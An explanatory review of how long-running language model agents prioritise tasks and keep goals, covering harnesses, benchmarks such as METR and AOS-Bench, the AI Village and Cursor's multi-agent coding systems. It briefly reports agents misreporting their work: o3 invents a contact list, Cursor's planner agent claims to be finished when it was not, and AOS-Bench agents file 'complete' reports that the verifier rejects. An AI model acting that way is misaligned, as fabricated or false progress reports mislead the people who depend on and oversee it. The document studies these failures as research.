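# Task prioritisation and goal persistence in long-running autonomous language model agents

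## What does it mean for a long-running agent to keep a goal?

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results, and decides its next action. Such agents used to work for a few minutes at a time. Many now work for hours or days on one assignment, and a few for weeks, alone or in groups. A run that long can contain thousands of decisions about what to do next. Even if each decision is sensible given the previous step, the final result can be very different from what the user asked for.

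Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the agent literature, write a working agent as

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment in which actions take effect, and $U$ the person or institution that delegates the work. The harness is the software around the model: it runs the loop, supplies the tools, stores files and decides when the run ends. The goal begins with $U$. It reaches $M$ only as text that $H$ puts in front of the model, so whether an agent keeps its goal depends on the harness as well as on the model.

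### The loop, and where the goal sits in it

Suppose someone tells an agent to win 100 subscribers for a new newsletter within a week. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can read at one step. It contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the sentence about 100 subscribers.
2. The harness sends the window to the model, which returns some reasoning and a tool call, perhaps a request to open the newsletter's dashboard.
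3. The harness executes the call.
4. It appends the result (4 subscribers so far) to the window.
5. It calls the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools or the run hits a limit on time or cost.

The model keeps nothing about the newsletter between calls, so at the five-hundredth call the agent has only what is in its window. Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents*, a practitioner's guide, that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up during a long job, and that performance degrades well before the limit. Harnesses work around this in several ways, each of which moves the goal to a different place.

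Compaction replaces older text in the window with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. If the replaced text includes the user's original request, the agent then works from the summary's version of it. "Win 100 subscribers by Sunday without paid advertising" could become "continue growing the newsletter", and the next compaction would summarise that summary. Osmani, an engineer, judges this repeated loss of fidelity to be the most common reason agents do things their users did not ask for, but he gives no count.

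Memory files are text on disk that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. The simplest arrangement Osmani describes is what programmers call the Ralph loop. A script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from that task and the stored notes, calls the agent, runs tests and records the outcome. It then starts again with a fresh context window, so the agent keeps the goal only as far as the task list reflects it.

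An agent can also start a subagent, a second agent with its own context window and a written task. At Cursor, which makes a code editor, planner agents write tasks for worker agents, which carry them out and leave the overall project to the planners. A subagent told to "write five posts about chess" cannot consider how those posts affect the subscriber count unless the task mentions that count.

By the middle of the week, the goal may exist in the original prompt, in a summary or two, in a plan file and in the instructions to subagents, and the wording may differ between them. No copy has priority by default. A harness can protect one by inserting the user's own words again after every compaction, or by keeping them in a file that the agent has no permission to change. According to Osmani, Anthropic's published designs include an append-only log of every event in a run and a plan file that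 the agent edits as it learns. The agent can therefore rewrite the goal in the plan file during ordinary work. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, similarly concludes that memory remains largely external to the model and that agents depend on outside instructions for their goals.

### Goals, tasks and drift

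The *goal* is the outcome someone assigned to the agent, here 100 subscribers in a week. A *task* is a piece of work that may serve the goal, such as writing a post, emailing the writer of a similar newsletter, or repairing the sign-up form. Nobody knows in advance which of these will bring in readers.

*Task prioritisation* means deciding which available task to do now, which to postpone and which to drop. With 60 subscribers on the fifth day, the agent has time for only one of two reasonable tasks: writing a sixth post or answering the people who commented on the first five.

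*Goal persistence* means continuing to act on the assigned goal until the agent meets it, someone entitled to revise it does so, or evidence shows that it is not worth pursuing. For example, an agent assigned to get 100 subscribers for a newsletter has persisted if it stops once it has 100, or if it switches to a different newsletter because its user tells it to. It has not persisted if it settles for 50 because another agent in a group chat thought that was enough.

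*Goal drift* occurs when an agent's actions gradually depart from its assigned goal without any instruction to change it. Between Monday and Thursday, the newsletter agent might move from finding readers to choosing fonts through a series of small, defensible steps. Agents often drift into *bookkeeping*, which is work on records about the work, such as trackers, logs, reports and plans. Some bookkeeping is necessary because a new session has no knowledge of earlier work without notes, but an agent can spend most of a week on it.

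The newsletter agent can therefore miss its target in two ways. It can fail at a task, for example because the sign-up form returns an error it cannot fix. It can also do competent work on the wrong task, such as building an excellent spreadsheet of newsletter statistics while the subscriber count stays at four. The second failure is harder to detect because the tool calls succeed, files appear, and a reviewer who checks each piece of work separately will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to compare the work with the goal to see the fault.

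Stronger models may still have this problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, in November 2026. He described a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants, which often leads to "mission creep". His review collects his own and other users' impressions and does not measure how often this happens.

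### How long agents run, and what the time horizon measures

Osmani distinguishes three meanings of "long-running": reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent whose memory and identity outlast any one task. On running time, he cites Anthropic's report of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. He also cites a physics solver that Claude Opus 4.6 built over a few days, and Project Vend, in which an instance of Claude ran an office vending business for a month. A developer chose to publish these cases, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

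The Russian technology site ixbt reports OpenAI's figures on ordinary use in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). According to these figures, agent working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. That is about 46 hours of agent work every 24 hours, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. Because the figures measure total working time, they don't show how long a single run lasts.

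The best-known number in this area measures something else. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task in a suite takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled contractors to do it. They then run the agent on each task six times and fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With $t$ for the human time, the curve has the form

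$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

As of August 2026, the latest entry in METR's log was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours. METR noted when it added the entry that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, so the figure is best read as a lower bound. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate has little to do with reliability, and the curve supports his objection. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. Taken at face value, the two figures imply $\beta = 1$, so the formula becomes $h/(h+t)$ and the model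 would fail about one in nine 2-hour tasks.

The absolute values of time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) conceded in January that its suite had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and without failures the upper end of the fitted curve is unconstrained. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic error in the human times changes horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changes the doubling time by less than 10%. Equal proportional increases in horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems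 hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR followed this on 20 November 2026 with a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

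The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Even if it were exact, it would not be the length of time an agent can work alone, a reading METR rejects outright. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring reduces open-endedness and the need for value judgements, and that none of the tasks in the original study involved other agents. Lee observes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing. A sixteen-hour horizon is decent evidence that an agent could build the newsletter's website, but the suite doesn't test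 whether the agent would see on Thursday that the website is no longer worth its time.

Agents succeed less often on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam uses such company data to derive an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous assignments and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. METR's horizons are hours long, partly because METR measures tasks by the time they take contractors who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the project can need far less. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard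 for an employee. In all three cases a person had already picked the task. According to ixbt, OpenAI's own staff still rate the agents below themselves at judging which research directions are promising.

### A public record of agents choosing for themselves

The AI Village provides one of the fullest public records of agents that must find their own tasks over weeks. The project gives models from competing companies open-ended goals and lets viewers watch. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and they all share a group chat. The staff assign a new goal every one to four weeks. From April to December 2025 they set 16 goals and used 19 models. The agents worked only part of each weekday, two hours at first and four to five by the end of the year, so each goal received between 20 and 80 hours of running time. The group grew from four agents to ten over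 the same months, and to eleven by the time the staff published their review of 2025.

One goal was to build a readership on the newsletter platform Substack. The most popular blog, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week. Other goals included raising money for charity and running a merchandise store, a chess tournament and an experiment with human participants.

Agents have missed goals because they lacked the skill to carry them out or because they worked on something else. During the store competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 could operate their computers well enough, but neglected their assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. The staff had not seen this neglect in the later GPT-5.2. They judge that agents from late 2025 stay on task longer, although their effectiveness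 often drops once the most obvious tasks are done.

It is unclear how far these observations generalise. The AI Village runs one instance of each model, with one accumulating memory, so a habit may come from the model or only from that instance's history. Gemini 2.5 recorded interface errors in its notes and afterwards tended to mistake its own misclicks for further bugs, but the staff do not know whether a fresh copy would have done the same. Agents also disrupt each other's work. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. In a few trials, a single agent working on a Village goal typically did about as well as the whole group.

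Most of these observations had no control runs, and conditions changed along with the models. Human viewers could advise the agents in the chat until partway through the store competition. Over time, the agents' daily hours increased, more agents joined, and the staff revised their guidance after incidents such as unsolicited mass emails. These changes may explain some of the improvement between spring and winter. The staff describe their findings as existence proofs. They show that an agent can abandon its goal for a spreadsheet, but controlled experiments would be needed to measure how often this happens.

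## How does a single agent decide what to work on next?

In the agent loop, the model returns an action without being asked which task to work on, so the agent works on whatever task that action serves. Suppose the last ten results in the newsletter agent's window concern a sign-up form that returns an error. The eleventh action will probably be another attempt at the form, and the sixth post will stay unwritten, although the agent never compared the two tasks. This is *implicit choice*, in which the next action follows from whatever stands out in the context. *Explicit choice* needs a list of tasks and a step in which the model or the harness orders and revises the list and takes a task from it.

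An agent can choose its work both explicitly and implicitly. It may pick "fix the form" from a list, then implicitly choose a few hundred times to carry on with it. The list determines which task the agent starts but has much less influence on when it moves on.

### BabyAGI and the task list

A well-known early attempt at explicit choice was BabyAGI, a short program that the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published in the spring of 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and thought GPT-4 might be able to run a whole company. Only after a friend had given the prototype its name did he realise that it would work better as an agent for tasks than as a founder. The project's description, *babyagi*, gives the length of the published version as 140 lines, of which 105 are code. The program repeats four steps without end:

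1. It takes the first task off a list.
2. It sends that task to the model together with the overall objective and some earlier results, and the model returns a result.
3. It stores the result in a database for later calls.
4. It asks the model for new tasks in the light of the last result, and then, in a separate call, asks the model to put the whole list in order.

The last call makes choosing the next task a separate step, so the choice depends heavily on what information the model receives in that call. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with a popular programming library, prints the prompts. The ordering call receives the task names, the objective and the number at which the list should start, but no information about how long a task takes, what it is worth or when it is due. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", which rules out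 dropping tasks, even though deciding what to drop is part of prioritisation.

The guide's sample run has the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco. After the first round the list held five tasks, with the writing of the report in third place. The agent completed one of them, on the day's temperature range. The model then proposed five more, among them research into historical weather patterns, and the ordering call placed all five ahead of the report, which fell to eighth place out of nine. The run hit its limit of three rounds before the agent got to the report. (It had no access to weather data either. The guide admits that BabyAGI can "pretend to execute tasks", and the temperature range changed between one result and the next.)

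One run with a toy objective says little about how often this happened. The arithmetic behind it is general, though. If the list has $L$ tasks and each round completes one and adds $n$, then

$$L_{\text{next}} = L - 1 + n.$$

In the sample run, $n$ was 5 both times. If $n$ stays above 1 and tasks leave the list only when finished, the list grows for as long as the program runs, and a task that keeps being ranked near the end is never done. A stronger model might rank the report higher, but the list would still grow.

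Nakajima has since archived the original in a snapshot that Ecosyste.ms' directory entry, *BabyAGI*, dates to September 2024. The task list is still in use, and in today's coding agents the model that does the work also tends to write, reorder and tick off its own to-dos. In the Ralph loop, by contrast, the script chooses the next task, and the agent can influence that choice only if it is allowed to edit the list.

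An agent can have a task on its list and still not turn to it at the right moment. A benchmark called PM-Bench tests this, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses it as a case study. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 83 things to do. At each step it reads a short scene and must select every task that is due now from a menu of the day's open tasks and three distractors. For 42 of the tasks, the cue appears in the scene. For another 15 the agent has to query a hidden source of information, and for the remaining 26 it has to check a hidden clock. An agent that only reacts to what it reads can therefore recognise about half of the tasks, and any others it gets right are guesses. To block such guesses, the study adds a check to the harness that stops the agent from selecting a timed task until it has read the clock. In one of the benchmark's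 own set-ups, the agent also keeps a five-item to-do list, which it rewrites in its replies.

### Three tasks and five hours

Suppose the newsletter agent has five hours left and gets credit only for tasks it finishes. It could write a long guest article for another publication (A), answer an editor who has offered to mention the newsletter in today's issue (B), or tidy its notes (C).

| Task | Hours needed | Value | Due |
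|---|---|---|---|
| A, guest article | 4 | 4 | end of hour 5 |
| B, reply to the editor | 1 | 3 | end of hour 2 |
| C, tidy the notes | 0.5 | 0.2 | end of hour 5 |

Three simple rules give three different results.

| Rule | What happens | Value earned |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival (A, B, C) | A is ready at hour 4 and B at hour 5, three hours late | 4 |
| Easiest first (C, B, A) | C and B are ready by 1.5; A would need until 5.5 | 3.2 |
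| Value per hour (B, A, C) | B is ready at hour 1 and A at hour 5 | 7 |

The three tasks take 5.5 hours in total, so the best possible result is 7. Ranking by value per hour achieves this because B earns 3 per hour, A earns 1 and C earns 0.4. Working from easiest to hardest gives the worst result, even though it completes tasks in the quickest succession.

Ranking by value per hour is fragile, however. If C were worth 0.6, its value per hour would be 1.2, higher than A's. The agent would do B, then C, and find that A no longer fits, for a total of 3.6. Whether the agent should do C depends on whether A still fits afterwards, and no score based on C alone can account for that. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves a similar result for several agents waiting for answers from one person. Each answer delays all the others, so the question the person should take first depends on what else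 is waiting, and no score computed task by task is always optimal. Value per hour also ignores deadlines. It worked in the original example because the urgent task happened to have the highest rate. If A were worth 16, the agent would start with A and miss the editor's deadline, for a total of 16 when 19 was possible.

Every version of the calculation needs a duration for each task, and language models are poor at estimating their own. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports four experiments on 68 tasks with four families of models. Before starting, the models overestimated their own running time by a factor of 4 to 7, and often gave minutes for work that took seconds. Overestimating every task by the same factor would not change the ranking by value per hour, but it would make the schedule wrong. With all durations multiplied by 4, the agent would expect 16 hours for A, 4 for B and 2 for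 C. It would conclude that A doesn't fit, that B will be late, and that it should tidy its notes instead. This example extrapolates from much shorter tasks, and the error may well shrink for jobs that last hours.

The same study asked models which of two tasks would take longer, and they did no better than chance, sometimes worse. Its pairs were deliberately misleading, since the task that looked more complex was not reliably the slower one. Many real comparisons are easier. To put B ahead of A, the agent needs

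$$\frac{v_B}{t_B} > \frac{v_A}{t_A}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{t_A}{t_B} > \frac{v_A}{v_B} = \frac{4}{3},$$

so it only has to notice that the article takes at least a third longer than the email. The experiment gives no reason to think a model would miss a difference of four to one.

An agent needs to keep track of the time as well as know its deadline. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested language model agents negotiating with each other under a time limit. They reached the fewest deals when the prompt stated the limit once at the start, more when each turn showed the seconds left, and most when each turn included a plain signal of urgency without numbers. The same model did well when the limit was a number of turns, so it was capable of closing a deal. An agent that read "by the end of hour 2" three hundred tool calls ago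 may be in a similar position to the agents that were told the limit only at the start. *AgentTime* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents kept failing at such tasks even when they could see timestamps.

The value of a task is even harder to estimate than its duration. A test can compare an estimated duration with the actual one, but nobody knows what the guest article will bring in until it is published. Judging which directions are promising is also a judgement of value, and OpenAI's researchers, as mentioned earlier, still rate agents below themselves at it.

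### Taking on work as it arrives

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University and Columbia University, built AOS-Bench to test how agents cope when new requests keep arriving. A dispatcher program releases tasks over time to a single agent, which can't see them in advance and doesn't know the schedule. The agent can look through the released tasks and *claim* one, which only marks it as taken. It can work on several tasks at once and hand some to subagents, but all the work shares four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. The tasks are command-line jobs, such as compiling a program or processing a dataset, and come mostly from existing benchmarks. After the run, a verifier for each task checks the files the agent left behind, regardless of what the agent reported about them.

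Zhu and colleagues prompted the agent to complete as many tasks as possible, as fast as possible. A medium workload has 10 tasks, which arrive over 20 minutes, and a limit of 150 minutes. A heavy one has 20 tasks, which arrive over an hour, and a limit of four hours. They assembled ten medium and five heavy workloads and aimed for three runs of each. For comparison, they also ran every task separately, with nothing else competing for the machine. They tested five pairs of model and harness. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with partial credit for partly correct work. The last column gives the share of heavy-workload tasks that the agent never claimed.

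| Model (harness) | Medium, alone | Medium, stream | Heavy, alone | Heavy, stream | Heavy, never claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 81.5 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (Codex) | 85.3 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 30.3 |
| Kimi-K3 (Kimi Code) | 74.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 15.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (Claude Code) | 74.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Claude Code) | 79.5 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 35.4 | 48.3 |

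When given tasks as a stream instead of one at a time, every system lost between 13 and 23 points on heavy workloads. On medium workloads the losses ranged from almost nothing to 25 points, and single-task scores predicted them poorly. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 were 0.6 points apart on single tasks, but when the same tasks came as a stream, GLM-5.3 delivered 54% and Kimi-K3 delivered 68%. Single-task skill still mattered on heavy workloads, where the five systems ranked in the same order in both settings. The stream also saved a lot of time, with all five systems producing more verified work per minute than when they took tasks one at a time, though for GPT-5.6-sol on heavy workloads the advantage was only 4%.

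Much of the loss came from tasks the agents never started. Claude Opus 5 claimed all 20 tasks in each of its 15 heavy runs and held at least six at once at its busiest. GLM-5.3 did the same in nine runs. In the other six it claimed between 5 and 10 tasks and never held more than two at a time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved much like this in all 15 of its runs. Both agents stayed active in these runs. In its six poor runs, GLM-5.3 issued between 145 and 281 shell commands but called the tool for taking on new tasks only 12 to 17 times. Most of those six runs used nearly the full four hours.

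This looks a lot like implicit choice. The error message from the current build is in the context window, while the eleven tasks waiting at the dispatcher appear there only if the agent asks for them. Requests for the next task made up 11% of Claude Opus 5's tool calls and 17% of Kimi-K3's, against about 3% for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. In two of GLM-5.3's six poor runs, the agent mentioned compaction in its final message, but this makes a crowded context window only a possible cause. Even in the runs where GLM-5.3 claimed all 20 tasks, it scored about 12 points below Claude Opus 5, so task intake does not explain the whole gap.

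The same agent can fall into this pattern in one run and avoid it in the next. In a separate test with 30 tasks, Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 in three runs with identical inputs. In the second run it held one task at a time. GLM-5.3 claimed 20, 8 and 8 tasks in its three runs of one heavy workload. A single trial on a long queue is therefore very weak evidence about an agent. An agent that works on few tasks at once can still complete most of them if it is fast. GPT-5.6-sol never held more than two in the 30-task test and completed 74 of 90 over three runs because of its speed. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which held one at a time, completed 11 and 5.

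### Why claiming more did not always deliver more

Zhu and colleagues then ran GLM-5.3 under four policies. Under *serial* execution, a driver program gives the agent one task at a time in order of arrival. *Native* management is the set-up already described, in which the agent decides for itself. *Guidance* adds a 134-line file of advice on resources and on taking in work. Under a *fixed concurrency of two*, the driver mechanically keeps two tasks running at a time.

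| Policy | Medium, success (%) | Heavy, success (%) | Heavy, claimed (%) | Heavy, "complete" reports that the verifier confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 39.5 | 28.6 | 30.0 | 80.4 |
| Native | 53.9 | 44.4 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Guidance | 60.2 | 39.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| Fixed at two | 56.6 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 87.4 |

Serial execution was clearly the worst policy. Giving the agent ten hours instead of four closed only about a quarter of the gap to native management on heavy workloads. The other three policies finished close together, and with only five heavy workloads, a difference of two or even five points may be noise. The fixed rule uses no information about the tasks, yet it did about as well as the agent's own management.

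When advised to take on more work, the agent claimed more tasks on both medium and heavy workloads. Success rose on medium workloads but fell by 5 points on heavy ones. There is no penalty for claiming a task, but one that is half finished when time runs out earns partial credit at most. Under native management, the agent held nearly four heavy tasks at a time but kept the processors no busier than the fixed rule did with two. No policy used more than 30% of the available processing power while tasks waited, so the agents were not short of computing capacity.

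Agents that start heavy tasks early could run short of memory. When the dispatcher released all the heavy tasks at once, GLM-5.3 typically claimed them after 5 minutes instead of 20. Its success rate dropped from 44% to 30%, and 7 of 15 runs went over the memory limit, compared with 2 of 15 before. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because the benchmark gives no credit for tasks completed after the first overrun, even though the machine didn't enforce the limit. A machine that did enforce it would probably have killed some of the programs, so the penalty is reasonable, but its size depends on the scoring rule.

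Agents also checked their work less reliably when they managed their own workload. The verifier rejected more than one in five of their reports that a heavy task was complete, compared with about one in eight under the fixed rule.

These results concern how much work an agent takes in and how it organises that work, not how it ranks tasks, as Zhu and colleagues stress. Their tasks have no deadlines, values or dependencies on one another, and the dispatcher hands them out first in, first out, so the agent cannot choose which one comes next. In the earlier three-task example, order of arrival finishes A then B, easiest first finishes C then B, and value per hour finishes B then A. Each rule completes two of the three tasks, so a benchmark without values or due times would give all three rules the same score, although the results were worth 4, 3.2 and 7 respectively.

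The losses in the stream also have causes other than poor scheduling. Tasks that ran alone had the whole machine and lacked the extra prompt about throughput, and the harness settings blocked web search for only three of the five systems.

### Evidence on ranking itself

Direct tests of whether agents put the right task first are scarce, and most of the related work covers only part of the problem.

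A simple rule does very well when the deadline and importance of each task are given as numbers. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) studied computing tasks that self-driving cars send to nearby servers, some critical for safety and others able to wait. Its rule gathers tasks in batches of 40, puts the critical ones first, orders them by deadline, and sends each to the server that can finish it soonest. In 60 simulated cases of 200 tasks each, the rule completed 90% of the critical tasks on time, against 84% for the best of 15 standard methods. Language model agents then adjusted the rule's settings once per batch, because a model call takes seconds, which is too slow for decisions about single tasks.

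The agents brought no improvement under a steady load. When a surge of critical tasks arrived mid-run, they brought an improvement of 0.005, which was statistically significant but tiny. The design limited what they could do, since the agent that reviewed the overall policy could act at most twice in a run. The study is still a useful warning against using a model where sorting would do. The newsletter agent can't simply sort its tasks, because they arrive without the numbers that sorting needs.

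Some tasks also have to be done in order because one needs the result of another. In *TPS-Bench*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 requests that each combine several smaller jobs, such as finding the dates of a holiday and then booking a hotel for them. A second model judged how much of each request the first had completed. On the harder half, GLM-4.5 worked almost strictly in sequence, with 35 rounds of tool calls per request, and completed 65% in an average of 218 seconds. GPT-4o made many calls in parallel and completed 45% in 77 seconds. QwQ-32B made nearly all its calls in a single round, even when one depended on the output of another, and completed 29%.

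These results don't show that slower is better, because the models differ in many ways besides their scheduling, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 62% in six rounds while Kimi-K2 reached only 52% in twenty. Xu and colleagues also trained a very small model on 100 examples, which cut running time by 14% and raised completion by 6%, so this kind of scheduling seems learnable. All of these models are at least a year old. In *TPS-Bench*, the user wants every part of the request done, so the agent never has to decide which part matters more.

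*First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can prioritise within a single request. Its benchmark, FTF-Bench, contains more than 3,500 screenshots from shopping, booking and map services, each with a request that mixes essential requirements and preferences, such as a non-smoking room for two, with breakfast if possible. Models often mistook preferences for requirements, or the reverse, and some recommended a room when none met the essential requirements. Accuracy improved substantially when Ju and colleagues told the models which requirements were essential, so a large part of the difficulty lay in recognising the priorities.

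The closest thing to a test of ranking between tasks is a part of Proactivity-Gym called Temporal Allocation, which *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces. Each scenario has a short period in which an urgent task competes with one that can wait, for time, attention or some shared resource. The agent doesn't receive the two tasks as a ready-made pair, and nobody asks it directly which to do now and which later. In some scenarios the user does state that there is only enough time or resources for one task, though the agent may still have to recover the other from earlier context. In run $r$, the agent earns $\text{now}_r = 1$ if it turns to the urgent task and $\text{later}_r = 1$ if it explicitly postpones the other. It passes only if it does both:

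$$\text{TA}_r = \text{now}_r \times \text{later}_r.$$

The second condition is a good idea, because an agent that answers the editor but forgets the article has made the right first move without prioritising. The test is otherwise lenient, since the agent only has to propose starting the urgent task, not finish it. The scenarios do not vary how long tasks take, which *Foundations of Proactive Agents* leaves to future work. Because the score depends on urgency, an agent could also pass by always choosing whatever is due soonest and putting off the rest, even when that task is hardly worth doing.

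## How do groups of agents divide the work?

When several agents share a goal, they need a way to decide which agent does what. Suppose three agents run the newsletter. If each reads the same task list and picks the most promising item, all three may write to the same editor while the sign-up form stays broken. They can avoid this by claiming tasks in a shared record, or by having one agent assign the tasks.

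Developers have tried both, mainly on large programming projects, which can be divided into parts and come with tests. The most detailed accounts come from Cursor and Anthropic, which were describing their own products. Controlled comparisons are rarer and mostly study groups that debate a single question.

### Twenty equal agents and one file

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026 by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, was the company's first account of agents that work on one program for weeks. It describes agents of equal status that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, so two agents could not claim the same task.

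Agents held the lock on the file too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account from February, Lin gives the figure as one to three.

A little arithmetic shows how a lock can do this. Suppose each task takes an agent time $w$ to do and time $h$ holding the lock. One agent finishes a task every $w + h$. A group can't finish tasks faster than one every $h$, because every task needs its turn with the lock. However many agents there are, the group is therefore at most

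$$\frac{w + h}{h} = 1 + \frac{w}{h}$$

times as fast as one agent. With 59 minutes of work and one minute of locking per task, up to 60 agents could share the file. A limit of two or three means that agents held the lock for between a third and a half of each cycle, if waiting was the only thing that slowed them down.

Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its update failed if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. This removed most of the waiting, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes and left the hard parts of the project untouched.

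Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which is plausible, but he didn't test it separately from other possible causes. An agent that picks its own tasks has reason to prefer a small fix, because it will probably succeed and probably won't conflict with other agents' edits. A redesign of the browser's page layout has neither advantage. If all twenty agents choose this way, each choice is reasonable, but nobody does the redesign. Locking rules determine which agent may take a task, but they don't give any agent a reason to take a hard one.

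### Planners, workers and a judge

In Lin's next design, most of the agents no longer chose their own tasks. A planner set out the approach, an executor turned it into tasks, and workers carried them out. A worker given a hard task couldn't swap it for an easy one. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the project needed another cycle, and if it did, that cycle started afresh.

This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle took as long as its slowest worker. Planning happened at the start of each cycle, so agents that went in a bad direction continued until the next one. Lin therefore merged the planner and executor into one agent that planned continuously, and dropped the judge because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The merged agent slept at random, stopped launching workers, did the coding itself and claimed to be finished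 when it was not. Lin lists nine jobs it had to do at once and concludes that it was overwhelmed.

The final design separates the jobs again, more strictly:

- A root planner owns the whole assignment and writes no code. It creates tasks without knowing which agents will pick them up.
- If part of the assignment is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner that owns only that part. Subplanners can do the same.
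- A worker completes one task in its own copy of the code. It then sends the planner a report that covers what it did, what worries it and where it deviated from the task.

Restricting each agent's role changes what it can do next. A planner that cannot code can only advance the project by creating more tasks, and a worker that knows nothing about the wider project has no easier task to turn to.

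Two other changes affected what workers did. At first, every commit (a saved change to the shared code) had to be free of errors. A single typo could stall the project, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. When Lin allowed a small number of errors, the agents went back to their tasks. He also removed an "integrator" agent that checked all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it, as they had for the lock.

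Planners still depended on the wording of the assignment to decide what mattered. When told to implement web specifications, they had workers concentrate on features that few sites use. They created only a few tasks when told to "generate many tasks", but planned much more ambitiously when asked for 20 to 100.

Lin's history is useful, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the designs, because he changed the prompts as well and gives no measurements except the speed of the locked group. He describes the result as far from optimal. Some agents ran far too long, and the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

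### What the browser agents produced

The browser, FastRender, took close to a week of continuous running and came to more than a million lines of code. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). People could stop the agents during a run but could not steer them. In another project, agents replaced the framework behind Cursor's own editor over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. That change passed early automated checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

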